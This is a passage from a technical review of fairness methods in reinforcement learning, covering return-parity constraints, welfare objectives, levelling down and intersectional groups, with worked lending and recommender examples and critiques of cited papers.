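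The experiments use Half-Cheetah, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The three groups are the standard robot, one with feet twice as large, and one that faces ten times the friction. In the maze, the standard robot fits through a nearby opening, while one five times its size has to take a longer route. The robots' reward is also the decision-maker's, so these tests don't cover cases where the two differ, such as a lender's profit and an applicant's benefit.

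With a tolerance of 1,000 for the running robots, plain PPO broke the constraint, while both fair versions stayed within it throughout training. In the maze, even the untrained policy was unfair, because random movement took the small robot to the goal sooner. Both fair versions reduced the gap to the tolerance of 0.5, partly by delaying the small robot's learning. These results are smoothed averages over ten random seeds, so single runs could have exceeded the tolerance. Satija and colleagues also evaluated the algorithms in ten test environments with new seeds, using the strictest tolerances (500 for the running robots). Neither fair version fully met its tolerance in these tests, but both came much closer than plain PPO.

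### Aligning the states that groups visit

Chi and colleagues start from the sources of a gap. They prove that for any two policies, the unnormalised returns of groups A and B satisfy

$$|\eta_A-\eta_B|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\|r_A-r_B\|_\infty+R\,\delta_\pi+d_{\mathcal F}(\mu_A,\mu_B)\Big).$$

The first term is the largest difference between the groups' reward functions for the same state and action. In the second, $R$ is the largest possible reward and $\delta_\pi$ measures how differently the policies treat the two groups in the same states, averaged over the states that one of the groups visits. The last term is the distance between the visitation distributions $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, which give the discounted share of time each group spends in each state. This distance is the most that the average of any function in a chosen class $\mathcal F$ can differ between the two distributions,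 and the class must include the expected reward in each state. The proof changes group A's return into group B's by replacing the reward function, then the policy, then the visited states, and bounds the change at each step.

If the groups share a reward function and a policy, only the last term remains. Chi and colleagues then write the bound as $d_{\mathcal F}(\mu_A,\mu_B)$ alone, mistakenly omitting the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the earlier example of permanent default, when the lender approves everyone in good standing and nobody else, members of A spend 36 per cent of discounted time in good standing and members of B 22 per cent. If $\mathcal F$ contains all functions with values between 0 and 1, the distance between the distributions is 0.14. The unnormalised returns are 3.57 and 2.17, so the gap is 1.40, which is ten times the shortened bound and equal to the full one. The omission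 doesn't change which policies minimise the distance, but anyone who used the distance to check a tolerance would be wrong by a factor of 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Equal visitation is also a stricter condition than return parity. If one group mostly watches comedies, the other mostly watches documentaries, and both are equally satisfied, their returns are equal but their visitation distributions are far apart.

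The algorithm builds on a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action and picks the highest. Chi and colleagues put a separate feature extractor for each group in front of a shared Q-network. Training alternates between improving the return estimates and changing the extractors so that the two groups' features become harder to tell apart. One version measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance,

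$$\max_{f}\;\left(\frac{1}{N_A}\sum_i f(h_A^i)-\frac{1}{N_B}\sum_j f(h_B^j)\right),$$

where $h_A^i$ and $h_B^j$ are the features of sampled states, and $f$ is a second network whose output may not change too steeply. At each alignment step, the algorithm adjusts only the extractor of the group with the higher return, to avoid harming the other. A second version uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of states within each group with the average similarity between groups.

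The theorem concerns the states that people actually visit, but the algorithm aligns the network's descriptions of those states, so the theorem doesn't cover this procedure. For example, the extractors could give every user the same description. The measured distance would then be zero, but if one group liked the resulting recommendations better, the gap would remain. Separate extractors also allow the system to treat two users with the same history differently, so the second term of the bound no longer vanishes.

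Chi and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens, which has a million film ratings, and Book-Crossing, which has more than a million book ratings. They divided users by gender or age and shrank one group to a tenth of its size to imitate an unequal population. A statistical model filled in missing ratings so that a simulated user could rate any item. Each user received 32 recommendations. They rescaled the ratings to between $-1$ and 1.

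Over five seeds, aligning more often reduced both the gap and overall satisfaction. The maximum mean discrepancy gave steadier training than the Wasserstein distance, with slightly higher returns but slightly larger gaps. The paper presents these results only as curves, with no table of final values. The method has no tolerance to set, so a designer has to try different alignment frequencies and see what gap results. CPO, the obvious competitor, did not converge on this problem.

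### Penalising the advantage

Another way to modify PPO is to lower the advantage of actions that go with unfairness. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, let $\Delta_t$ be the gap between groups at step $t$, calculated from everything that has happened so far in the run, and $\omega$ the gap they are willing to tolerate. They replace the advantage by

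$$\beta_0\hat A_t-\beta_1\left[\Delta_t-\omega\right]_+-\beta_2\,I_t\left[\Delta_{t+1}-\Delta_t\right]_+.$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the ordinary estimated advantage, $[x]_+$ is $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $I_t$ is 1 when the gap exceeds $\omega$ and 0 otherwise. The $\beta_1$ term penalizes states where the gap exceeds $\omega$, and the $\beta_2$ term penalizes actions that widen such a gap. Suppose $\omega=0.05$ and the gap is 0.10. If an approval would raise the gap to 0.12 and a refusal would lower it to 0.09, both actions get a penalty of $0.05\beta_1$, and only the approval gets a further penalty of $0.02\beta_2$.

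The $\beta_1$ term lowers the advantage of every action in a state by the same amount. In an ordinary policy gradient such a shift cancels out on average, so the term can influence PPO only through the limit on large policy changes. The $\beta_2$ term does distinguish between actions, but it accounts for only the next step. The network that estimates future returns is trained on the ordinary reward alone, so a loan that widens the gap ten steps later is not penalized when the lender grants it. With a penalty in the reward, the later gap would count against that loan.

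Even so, the method did well in simulation. One task was the search for incidents described earlier, here with six units of attention. Penalising the advantage worked about as well as penalising the reward when there were five sites, and gave a higher reward and a smaller gap when there were ten. CPO was about as fair with ten sites but took two to three times as long to train. In a vaccination task on a small social network, penalising the reward was as fair as penalising the advantage and slightly better overall.

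In the lending task, both PPO methods with fairness penalties earned more than PPO without one. A fairness requirement can't raise the highest achievable profit, since an unconstrained lender could adopt the same fair policy. The unconstrained learner must therefore have failed to find the most profitable policy, so this comparison is better evidence about training than about how much profit fairness costs.

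### Changing the reward

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave the learning algorithm alone and change the reward it receives. Their starting point is a measure of how similarly two people will fare. Under a policy $\pi$, the bisimulation distance between a person in state $s$ of group A and a person in state $s'$ of group B is

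$$d^\pi\big((s,A),(s',B)\big)=\left|R^\pi(s,A)-R^\pi(s',B)\right|+\gamma\,W_1(d^\pi)\big(\tau^\pi(\cdot\mid s,A),\,\tau^\pi(\cdot\mid s',B)\big).$$

The first part of $d^\pi$ compares expected immediate rewards. The second compares the distributions of next states, $\tau^\pi$, by the Wasserstein distance, using $d^\pi$ itself as the distance between individual states. Two people are close if they receive similar rewards and move to states that are also close.

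Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues prove that the difference between two people's expected returns is at most this distance, so their returns are equal when the distance is zero. They conclude that minimising the distance produces demographic parity, but this holds only if the minimum is small enough, which it may not be if some gap is unavoidable.

To reduce the distance, the method adds a learned correction to the reward and trains it to equalise the expected rewards of people at matching positions in the two groups' distributions. Some versions also alter the credit scores the lender sees, but not the applicants' true chances of repayment. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns a policy from the corrected reward.

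The theorem doesn't guarantee that this makes the original process fair. Suppose a lender earns 0.5 per step from members of A and 0.2 from members of B. A correction that adds 0.3 to the reward for every decision about B, whether approval or refusal, equalises the rewards without giving the lender any reason to change a decision. The reward in the lending experiments is also the bank's profit, so equalising it doesn't necessarily equalise lending.

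Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared several methods over ten seeds, with five test episodes per seed. They used a lending task, a harder version in which repayment also depends on a hidden trait, and a college admissions task in which applicants can pay to raise their test scores. The gaps below are differences in true positive rate, which is based on repayment in the lending tasks and on success in college in the admissions task.

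| Method | Lending: return | Gap | Hidden trait: return | Gap | Admissions: return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,869 | 0.54 | 2,013 | 0.60 | 194 | 0.78 |
| Lagrangian-PPO | 3,440 | 0.25 | 2,008 | 0.15 | 152 | 0.34 |
| Advantage penalty | 3,366 | 0.06 | 1,916 | 0.05 | 172 | 0.14 |
| Long-term benefit rate | 3,636 | 0.02 | 2,111 | 0.00 | 202 | 0.08 |
| Bisimulation, with PPO | 3,583 | 0.00 | 2,116 | 0.00 | 192 | 0.00 |

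The bisimulation method closed the gap in every task, but with a true positive rate of 1.00 in both groups, the same rate a lender would get by approving every application. This rate is hard to reach any other way when people with the same score may or may not repay, because refusing applicants at any score will sometimes exclude someone who would have repaid. The method may therefore have learned to approve nearly everyone, which is fair by this measure and still profitable in this simulator.

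The table is also a poor test of Lagrangian-PPO, which was meant to equalize returns rather than true positive rates. Correcting the reward alone gave almost the same results as also altering the observed scores.

### A penalty among many learners

In the methods so far, one decision-maker chooses for everyone. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, study a game in which the members of the groups make their own decisions. The players grow and eat berries, some preferring red and others blue. Half of the players can move on every turn and half only on every second turn. The authors train a separate policy for the fast players and the slow ones, with a penalty in the loss function:

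$$\alpha\sum_{x,y}\left|\mathrm{Rew}_x-\mathrm{Rew}_y\right|+\beta\sum_{x,y}\left|V_x(e)-V_y(e)\right|.$$

Each sum is over pairs of one fast and one slow player. The first part compares the total rewards the two players have collected, and the second compares the rewards the networks predict the players will collect from the current state $e$.

As printed, the first part of the formula cannot change a policy, because the rewards collected in a finished game are fixed numbers and their gradient with respect to the network's parameters is zero. The second part brings the predictions closer together and affects behaviour only indirectly. The experiments showed no clear relationship between the two weights and the gap. The gap between fast and slow players shrank most with $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.25$. When La Malfa and colleagues compared fast and slow players with the same berry preference,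 a policy with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ did about as well as any. Either the code differs from the printed formula, or chance differences between training runs are large.

The best settings cut the gap by 50 to 60 per cent compared with ordinary PPO. With $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=0.25$, fast players lost 56 per cent of their rewards and slow players 53 per cent. The paper defines the gap as a difference in rewards, so lower rewards alone would account for some of the reduction. For example, if fast players earn 100 and slow players 80, halving all rewards cuts the gap from 20 to 10.

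### Penalties that never settle

Multiplier methods also have a weakness that better networks would not fix. They turn a constraint into a weighted term in the reward, and when the best fair policy has to randomise, there may be no weighting that makes it the only optimal policy.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves between a base and two sites. From the base it has to go to one of the sites, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its available moves with equal probability, it meets these requirements by spending exactly a third of its time in each place.

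Suppose the robot instead receives a reward of 1 per step at the base and fixed rewards $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ at the sites. If both site rewards are below 1, the best policy alternates between the base and the higher-reward site. If they are also equal, the robot can split its visits between the sites, but each site still gets only a quarter of its time on average. If either site reward is above 1, the robot stays at the higher-reward site forever. If both are 1, every policy is equally good, so maximizing reward need not produce the right one.

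Adjusting the weights during training doesn't solve this. In the process of Wen and colleagues, a changing penalty made the learner switch back and forth between two unfair policies, and changing the policy gradually doesn't stop the swings. Let $q$ be the probability of action 1, so that the minority's return is $q$ and the decision-maker's is $1-q$. With a tolerance of 0.1, the best fair policy has $q=0.4$. The learner maximises $(1-q)+\nu(q-0.4)$ and raises $\nu$ while $q$ is below 0.4. If both change gradually in the direction of their gradients,

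$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\nu-1,\qquad\frac{d\nu}{dt}=0.4-q.$$

These equations describe a steady oscillation around $q=0.4$ and $\nu=1$. Starting from $q=0.2$ and $\nu=1$, the probability keeps swinging between 0.2 and 0.6. Its average over a full cycle is 0.4, which is fair, but the policy violates the tolerance half the time. Whether the final policy is fair therefore depends on when training stops.

One remedy is to add a penalty on the squared violation, which in this example damps the swings until $q$ settles at 0.4. This works only if the policy can randomise, as PPO's can. A deep Q-network that always picks the highest-valued action can only produce $q=0$ or $q=1$, so the method of Chi and colleagues could not get the gap below 1/2 here.

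Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to adjust the multiplier after training. They train a policy that takes both the ordinary state and the multiplier as inputs. During deployment, the system raises the multiplier when a requirement is not met and lowers it when the requirement is exceeded. They prove that the running averages then meet every requirement in the long run, and that the average objective comes within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the step size of the multiplier and $B$ bounds how far any reward can be from its target.

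A smaller step size $\eta$ brings the objective closer to the optimum, but fairness takes more updates to achieve. After $K$ updates, the average shortfall is at most the current multiplier divided by $\eta K$. With a multiplier of 1 and $\eta=0.01$, this bound is 0.1 after 1,000 updates and 0.01 after 10,000.

The guarantee covers the running average, so it doesn't make the policy fair at any particular moment. A lender using this method would favour B's applicants when B had fallen behind and stop once B had caught up. Two people from B with identical records could get different decisions because they applied in different months.

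### What survives function approximation

The inequalities of Satija and colleagues, Chi and colleagues, and Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues hold for any policy, including neural network policies. But they concern true advantages, visitation distributions and bisimulation distances, and a large system has only estimates of these. The $\xi$ in Satija and colleagues' bound is especially hard to estimate because it is a maximum over all states, including unvisited ones. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues replace the distance in their theorem with a simpler one between normal distributions from a learned model, and note that convergence proofs for methods like theirs remain an open problem.

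None of the fairness methods above comes with a proof that a neural network will reach the best fair policy, or that its policies will stay within the tolerance during training. The result of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes a policy that is optimal for every value of the multiplier, but a trained network can only approximate such a policy.

Approximation errors need not shrink with more data. In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) prove that a related method has regret and total constraint violation that grow only like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, but their proof is for problems small enough to list every state. They note that existing results for general families of policies include approximation errors that can grow in proportion to $T$. For example, if a network's best policy falls 0.01 short per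 step, the total shortfall is 10 after 1,000 steps and 10,000 after a million.

A test of the finished policy doesn't depend on the network's size or training method, and it needs about 22,000 people per group, the same as the earlier check of a starting policy. If developers use the same test data to choose among 100 candidate policies, they need about 45,000 per group for the same accuracy, because some unfair candidates may look fair by luck. The result applies only to the population or simulator that supplied the data, and people have to live under the policy for as long as the return takes to measure.

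### From simulations to real populations

The robot experiments show that a learner can keep the difference between two groups' returns within a limit while improving a complicated policy. They are weak evidence about lending or health care, and Satija and colleagues acknowledge that fairness isn't an inherent issue in these tasks. Each group of robots also supplied the same amount of training data at every update. In a real population, a small minority supplies less data, so estimates of its return are noisier.

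Lending simulations address a relevant problem, but their results, including whether fairness reduces a lender's earnings, depend heavily on assumptions about borrowers. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues added the hidden trait to their simulator because they thought it unrealistic for repayment to depend on the credit score alone. Their fair lender earned 7 per cent less than ordinary PPO in the original version and 5 per cent more with the hidden trait.

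The recommender experiments draw on real ratings, and the task is sequential because the system learns more about each user over 32 recommendations. But the simulated users' tastes don't change in response to what the system recommends, so the experiments leave out the feedback that motivated work on long-term fairness.

None of these studies compares its networks with an exact optimum, although simple versions of the tasks would allow it. In Yu and colleagues' lending task, for example, there would be only 14 states if each applicant's state were just a group and one of the seven credit scores. A linear program could then compute the best fair policy. Comparing the trained networks with that policy would show how far their profit falls short and how much of the remaining gap better training could remove.

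## Lowering the better-off group, and objectives that raise the worst-off group

Even the exact best fair policy can leave one group worse off and help nobody. In the earlier lending example, a first loan to a member of group B lost the bank 12, and the cheapest way to equalise returns was to lend to everyone. Suppose the first loan loses 30 instead. As before, $a$ is the share of time the bank spends lending to A, and $x$ the share it spends making first loans to B. Each first loan leads to later loans worth 9, so the bank's normalised return is $a-21x$, and the groups' returns are $G_A=2a$ and $G_B=20x$. Exact parity requires $a=10x$, which leaves the bank with

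$$a-21x=-11x.$$

This is highest at $x=0$, so the best fair policy lends to nobody. A's return falls from 1 to 0, B's stays at 0, and the bank's falls from 0.5 to 0. A looser tolerance doesn't help B either. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the bank approves 20 per cent of applications from A and none from B.

Reaching equality in this way, by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other, is levelling down.

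### Holding back the faster group

Satija and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world. Two groups start at similar distances from a goal, but members of the first move exactly as intended, while members of the second often slip. Without the fairness constraint, the first group arrives sooner. With it, the first group takes a slightly longer route, so both groups need about the same time.

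The delay in the small robots' learning in their maze was of the same kind. It lasted until the large robots had learned to reach the goal consistently, but it did not help the large robots because the two groups never interact.

Satija and colleagues warn against using their algorithms where this kind of fairness may be unsuitable, and say that raising the lower group's performance would be preferable. They suggest changing the environment as well as the policy. For example, the designer of the maze could pay to widen the opening that is too small for the large robots. In the lending example, a subsidy of 12 for each first loan to B would change the bank's return under exact parity from $-11x$ to $+x$. The best fair policy would then lend to everyone.

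Learning which change to make to the environment is harder than learning a policy. Data from the old environment may no longer apply in the new one, and Satija and colleagues expect the designer would have to give up the guarantee that no constraints are violated during learning. They point to existing methods that search for an environment and a policy together, but leave combining these methods with fairness constraints to future work.

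### The case for equality

Levelling down is less of a worry when the good is scarce. If a college has 100 places, admitting fewer people from A frees places for B, so equalising admissions transfers a benefit instead of destroying it. Neither the robots nor the bank in the example faces such a limit.

A gap between groups can itself cause harm. In Satija and colleagues' college example, unequal admissions discourage one group from applying, and guaranteeing that group a minimum number of places might not prevent this. They also note that regulation such as the European AI Act might prohibit a lender from adding to existing disparities, for example by rejecting more applications from one group than another.

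Parity is also easier to audit, because an auditor only has to compare the groups' returns. Checking that the worst-off group's return is as high as possible would require knowing what every other policy could achieve.

None of these arguments supports lending to nobody. A lender can rule that out by adding a floor to the parity constraint, such as a return of at least 0.2 for each group. In the example with a loss of 30, however, the bank's return is $-0.11$ under exact parity with this floor, compared with 0.29 under the floor alone.

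### Raising the minimum

Minimax fairness drops the comparison between groups and maximises the lowest group return:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_z\, G_z^\pi.$$

A decision-maker with its own interests is more likely to accept a floor $\alpha$ and maximise its own return subject to $G_z^\pi\ge\alpha$ for every group. Both versions fit the linear program for return parity because each floor is a linear inequality in the occupancy measure. With a loss of 30 on the first loan, the choices compare as follows.

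| Requirement | A's return | B's return | Bank's normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gap of at most 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Exact parity | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least 0.2 for each group | 1 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Highest possible minimum | 1 | 1 | −0.55 |

Any positive floor up to about 0.47 leaves the bank and both groups better off than exact parity does. But a floor doesn't limit the gap, which is 0.8 in the fourth row. Maximising the minimum closes the gap in this example because everyone can receive every loan. It may leave a gap when one group's best achievable return is lower than the other's.

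### Overlapping groups

Equal returns by race and by gender don't guarantee equal returns for combinations of the two. Suppose four subgroups are the same size, and white women and Black men have a return of 0.8 while white men and Black women have 0.2. The average is then 0.5 for each race and each gender. Checking every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since 20 yes-or-no attributes define about a million subgroups.

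Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, give algorithms that don't have to list the groups. A function $g(s)$ is 1 if state $s$ belongs to group $g$ and 0 otherwise, and a state can belong to many groups. The return of group $g$ over an episode of $H$ steps is

$$V^g(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\,g(s_t)\right].$$

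The algorithms treat the problem as a repeated game between a learner, who chooses policies, and a regulator, who chooses which groups to protect. The regulator attaches a weight $\lambda_g$ to each group, and the learner looks for the best policy under the reward

$$r_\lambda(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_g\lambda_g\left(r(s,a)\,g(s)-\frac{\alpha}{H}\right).$$

In the simplest version, the regulator finds the group furthest below the floor $\alpha$ and gives it a fixed weight $C$. If every group meets the floor, no group gets any weight. With $C=25$, a reward in the worst-off group counts 26 times as much as a reward outside it. After many rounds, the algorithm returns a random choice among all the learner's policies.

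This approach moves the difficulty into two subroutines, which Eaton and colleagues call oracles. One must find a nearly optimal policy for any single reward function. The other must find the group that minimises a weighted sum over states, without listing all the groups. Eaton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms are efficient only if both subroutines are. The guarantees then depend on the problem:

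- When there are few enough states to list, the number of rounds grows polynomially with the number of states and only logarithmically with the number of groups. The regulator adds random noise to its past records before it picks a group, which keeps its choices from reacting too sharply to each new policy. The bound contains the sixth power of the number of states, so it is large even for small problems.
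- When there are too many states to list, a similar guarantee holds if a small set of test states can tell any two groups apart. Groups defined by combinations of $d$ yes-or-no attributes have such a set, with $d$ members.
- For arbitrary groups, both players respond to the average of the other's past choices. Eaton and colleagues prove that this reaches an equilibrium in the limit, but it can take exponentially long.

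All three guarantees concern the average over the returned policies, so a single policy may leave some group far below the floor. In the same way, a learner can switch between two unfair policies and look fair on average because their unfairness cancels out. Eaton and colleagues propose penalising each policy's shortfall without giving credit for any surplus elsewhere. The penalty then depends non-linearly on a group's whole return, so the learner can no longer turn it into an ordinary reward for each step.

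Another problem is that $V^g$ measures a group's total rather than its average per member. Rewards are never negative, so a subgroup's total can't exceed that of any group containing it. The worst-off group will therefore tend to be the smallest combination of attributes, however well its members do. If nobody has a particular combination, that group's total is zero under every policy, and maximising the minimum no longer distinguishes between policies. Eaton and colleagues allow a separate floor for each group, so setting floors in proportion to group size avoids this.

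Their experiment uses a small network built so that well-connected nodes attract more connections. At each step the learner moves along an edge or stays put, and nodes with more outgoing edges give a higher reward per step (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3). Without a floor, the learner goes to one of the nodes with the highest reward and stays there. With a floor of 0.04 per step for each of the three groups of nodes, the third algorithm met all three floors after a few rounds.

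To meet a floor of 0.04 per step in each group, the learner must spend 40 per cent of its time in the poorest group, 20 per cent in the middle one and 13 per cent in the richest. If it spends the rest in the richest group too, it earns 0.20 per step in total instead of the 0.30 it could earn without the floor, even ignoring the time spent travelling. Eaton and colleagues found that raising the floor lowered total reward and brought the groups' rewards together until they were equal. The three groups don't overlap, so the experiment doesn't test the algorithms on overlapping groups, which they were designed to handle.

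### Whether minimax solutions dominate equal ones

Every group does at least as well under a minimax policy as under any policy that equalises returns. If an equalising policy gives every group a return of $v$, the highest achievable minimum is at least $v$, so a minimax policy gives every group at least $v$. Eaton and colleagues say that every group has a higher reward in the minimax solution, but the two policies can coincide, as they do in the lending example with a loss of 12.

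The argument also depends on exact equality. Suppose one policy gives two groups 0.58 and 0.49, and another gives both 0.50. The first satisfies parity with a tolerance of 0.1. A minimax rule still selects the second, and the better-off group loses 0.08.

More importantly, the claim concerns only what the groups receive. In the setting of Eaton and colleagues, the learner maximises the same reward that the groups receive, so there is no separate return to consider. A bank, however, has its own return. With a loss of 30, the minimax policy gives each group 1 and the bank $-0.55$, while exact parity gives all three 0. The groups do better under the minimax policy and the bank does better under exact parity, so neither policy dominates.

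If the bank maximises profit subject to a fixed floor on each group's return, group B may do worse than under parity. With a loss of 12 and a floor of 0.2, the bank gives B exactly 0.2 and earns 0.47. Under exact parity, B would get 1 and the bank would earn 0.35. A low floor protects B from total refusal, but parity helps B far more when raising B's return is the cheapest way for the bank to comply.

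### Welfare functions between the average and the minimum

Maximising the minimum return ignores everyone but the worst-off group, which may be very hard to help. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* that a system might then serve that group at everyone else's expense. A welfare function combines all the groups' returns into one number, and many such functions favour worse-off groups without ignoring the rest.

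The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

$$W_{\text{Gini}}(G)=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,G_{(i)},\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge0,\quad\sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $G_{(1)}$ is the lowest return. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns:

$$W_{\text{Nash}}(G)=\left(\prod_{i=1}^n G_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

The next table compares three policies for two groups, with Gini weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

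| Returns of A and B | Average | Minimum | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.7 | 3.16 |
| 7 and 3 | 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 4.58 |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first policy has the highest average, and the last has the highest minimum and no gap. Gini and Nash welfare are both highest under the middle policy, which has a gap of 4. Neither function puts a limit on the gap.

For two groups, Gini welfare equals the average return minus $(w_1-w_2)/2$ (here 0.2) times the gap, so it resembles an average return with a fairness penalty. But as long as both weights are positive, lowering A's return without raising B's lowers Gini welfare.

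An advantage of Nash welfare is that its ranking of policies doesn't depend on each group's units. If a change of units doubled B's returns, the minimum would be highest under the middle policy (6, against 4 under the last one), but every Nash figure would grow by the same factor, so the Nash ranking wouldn't change. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* states in its abstract that Nash welfare is the only objective that satisfies all four of the paper's fairness axioms. Nash welfare is zero whenever any group's return is zero, however well the others do.

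Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, use a family of functions with an adjustable parameter:

$$F_\alpha(G)=\sum_i\frac{G_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}\quad(\alpha\ne1),\qquad F_1(G)=\sum_i\log G_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ measures aversion to inequality and isn't a floor. At $\alpha=0$ the function is the plain sum, at $\alpha=1$ it ranks policies as Nash welfare does, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the minimum. Suppose two jobs share one machine, and each unit of machine time is worth 3 to the first job and 1 to the second. The sum is highest when the first job gets all the time. At $\alpha=1$ each job gets half the time, for returns of 1.5 and 0.5. Maximising the minimum gives the first job a quarter of the time, and both jobs have a return of 0.75.

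### Averaging before or after measuring welfare

When a policy is random, the Nash welfare of its expected returns can differ from its expected Nash welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) compares a policy that tosses a coin and gives everything to one of two users with a policy that gives each user a little less than half. If the coin toss gives one user a return of 1 and the other 0, each user's expected return is 0.5, so the Nash welfare of expected returns is 0.5. But one user gets nothing in every run, so the expected Nash welfare is 0. If the second policy gives each user 0.4, it scores 0.4 on both measures.

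The right measure depends on whom each run affects. If a lender tosses a separate coin for each of thousands of applicants, the welfare of expected returns describes the outcome well. A delivery company that runs one system for all its customers affects everyone with a single run, and customers who get no deliveries in that run don't benefit from other runs that could have happened but didn't.

The two measures also differ greatly in computational difficulty. Every group's expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, and a concave function of linear quantities is concave. Maximising the welfare of expected returns is therefore a convex problem whenever the welfare function is concave. Cousins and colleagues prove that standard methods can then find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, if welfare also changes at a bounded rate as returns change. For Gini welfare with two groups,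 the problem is even a linear program: maximise $t$ subject to

$$t\le w_1G_A+w_2G_B,\qquad t\le w_2G_A+w_1G_B.$$

The smaller right-hand side is always the one that gives the larger weight to the lower return.

Maximising expected Nash welfare is hard even approximately. Fan and colleagues prove this with a process that presents $m$ indivisible items one at a time. In state $j$, the decision-maker gives item $j$ to one of $n$ users, who receives its value to them as a reward. A policy that maximises expected Nash welfare therefore divides the items to maximise Nash welfare. Earlier work had shown that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a certain constant factor of the maximum for that division problem. The same limit applies to finding the policy, even though nothing in the process is random or unknown.

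Lotteries make the version based on expected value easy. Giving an item to one of two users, each with probability one half, splits its expected value between them as if the item were divisible, but in any single run one user gets the whole item.

A good policy for expected welfare may also have to depend on past rewards. Fan and colleagues describe an assistant that buys desserts for a household and should take into account whose favourite it bought last week. Their learning algorithm stores the rewards each user has received so far and chooses the action with the highest estimated welfare, counting past and future rewards together. They prove that it converges, but given the hardness result, it can't be expected to reach the optimum efficiently in every case. In two simulated environments, it achieved higher expected Nash welfare than methods that maximise a weighted sum of rewards.

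### Learning to maximise welfare

Familiar learning methods can fail under welfare objectives even in tiny problems. Cousins and colleagues consider three actions that give two groups rewards of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$. The third maximises the minimum reward, but neither group would choose it for itself. If the groups took turns directing exploration for their own benefit, the learner would probably collect too little data on the third action. With only the first two actions and a discount factor of at least 1/2, policy iteration, a standard planning method, never converges because it keeps switching entirely to the action that rewards whichever group is behind.

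Their learner, E4, keeps a list of states where it has tried every action often enough for its estimates to be reliable. At each step it either explores or returns a policy whose welfare is within a chosen margin of the best. With high probability, every policy it returns meets this standard, and the number of exploratory actions is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. For ten states, two actions, two groups, $\gamma=0.9$, rewards of at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is over 100 trillion exploratory actions, even with the hidden constant set to 1. Cousins and colleagues also warn that exploration could harm some groups more than others, which their guarantee does not prevent.

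The theorem covers Gini welfare and the minimum but not Nash welfare, because Nash welfare can change too sharply near zero. If one group's return is 1 and the other's rises from 0 to 0.0001, Nash welfare rises from 0 to 0.01, so a tiny error in estimating a return can cause an error a hundred times larger in Nash welfare.

Ju and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every reward exceeds a fixed positive amount. A loan reward of 0 for a refusal violates the assumption, although one could add a small constant to all rewards at the cost of slightly changing the objective. Their algorithm solves a convex program with optimistic estimates of the rewards and transitions, which leads it to try actions it knows little about. For $N$ groups, $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, its regret is

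$$\tilde O\left(C_F\,H^2N^2S\sqrt{AK}\right),$$

where $C_F$ depends on the welfare function. An earlier bound for Nash welfare, in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, grows like $H^N$, or 100,000 for five groups and ten steps. As Ju and colleagues note, the bounds aren't comparable. The earlier one measures losses in the product of the groups' returns, which can itself be as large as $H^N$, while theirs measures losses in the sum of the logarithms.

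Regret in these papers means lost welfare, so low regret doesn't show that the groups' returns were ever close. Regret also leaves out the decision-maker's reward, unless the designer includes the decision-maker as another beneficiary.

A designer may not know in advance how much weight to give the worst-off user. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) address this by training one neural network that takes the Gini weights as an input, so the designer can choose among many policies after training. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one user more without giving another less.

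They prove that at least one policy that maximises Gini welfare also maximises some fixed weighted sum of returns. This result holds only if policies can be randomised. Suppose the deterministic policies give two users returns of $(10,0)$, $(0,10)$ and $(4,4)$. For any fixed weights that sum to 1, either $(10,0)$ or $(0,10)$ has a weighted sum of at least 5, so $(4,4)$ is never selected. But with Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1, $(4,4)$ has a welfare of 4, while the other two have a welfare of 1. Choosing between the first two policies by coin toss does better still, because it gives each user an expected return of 5.

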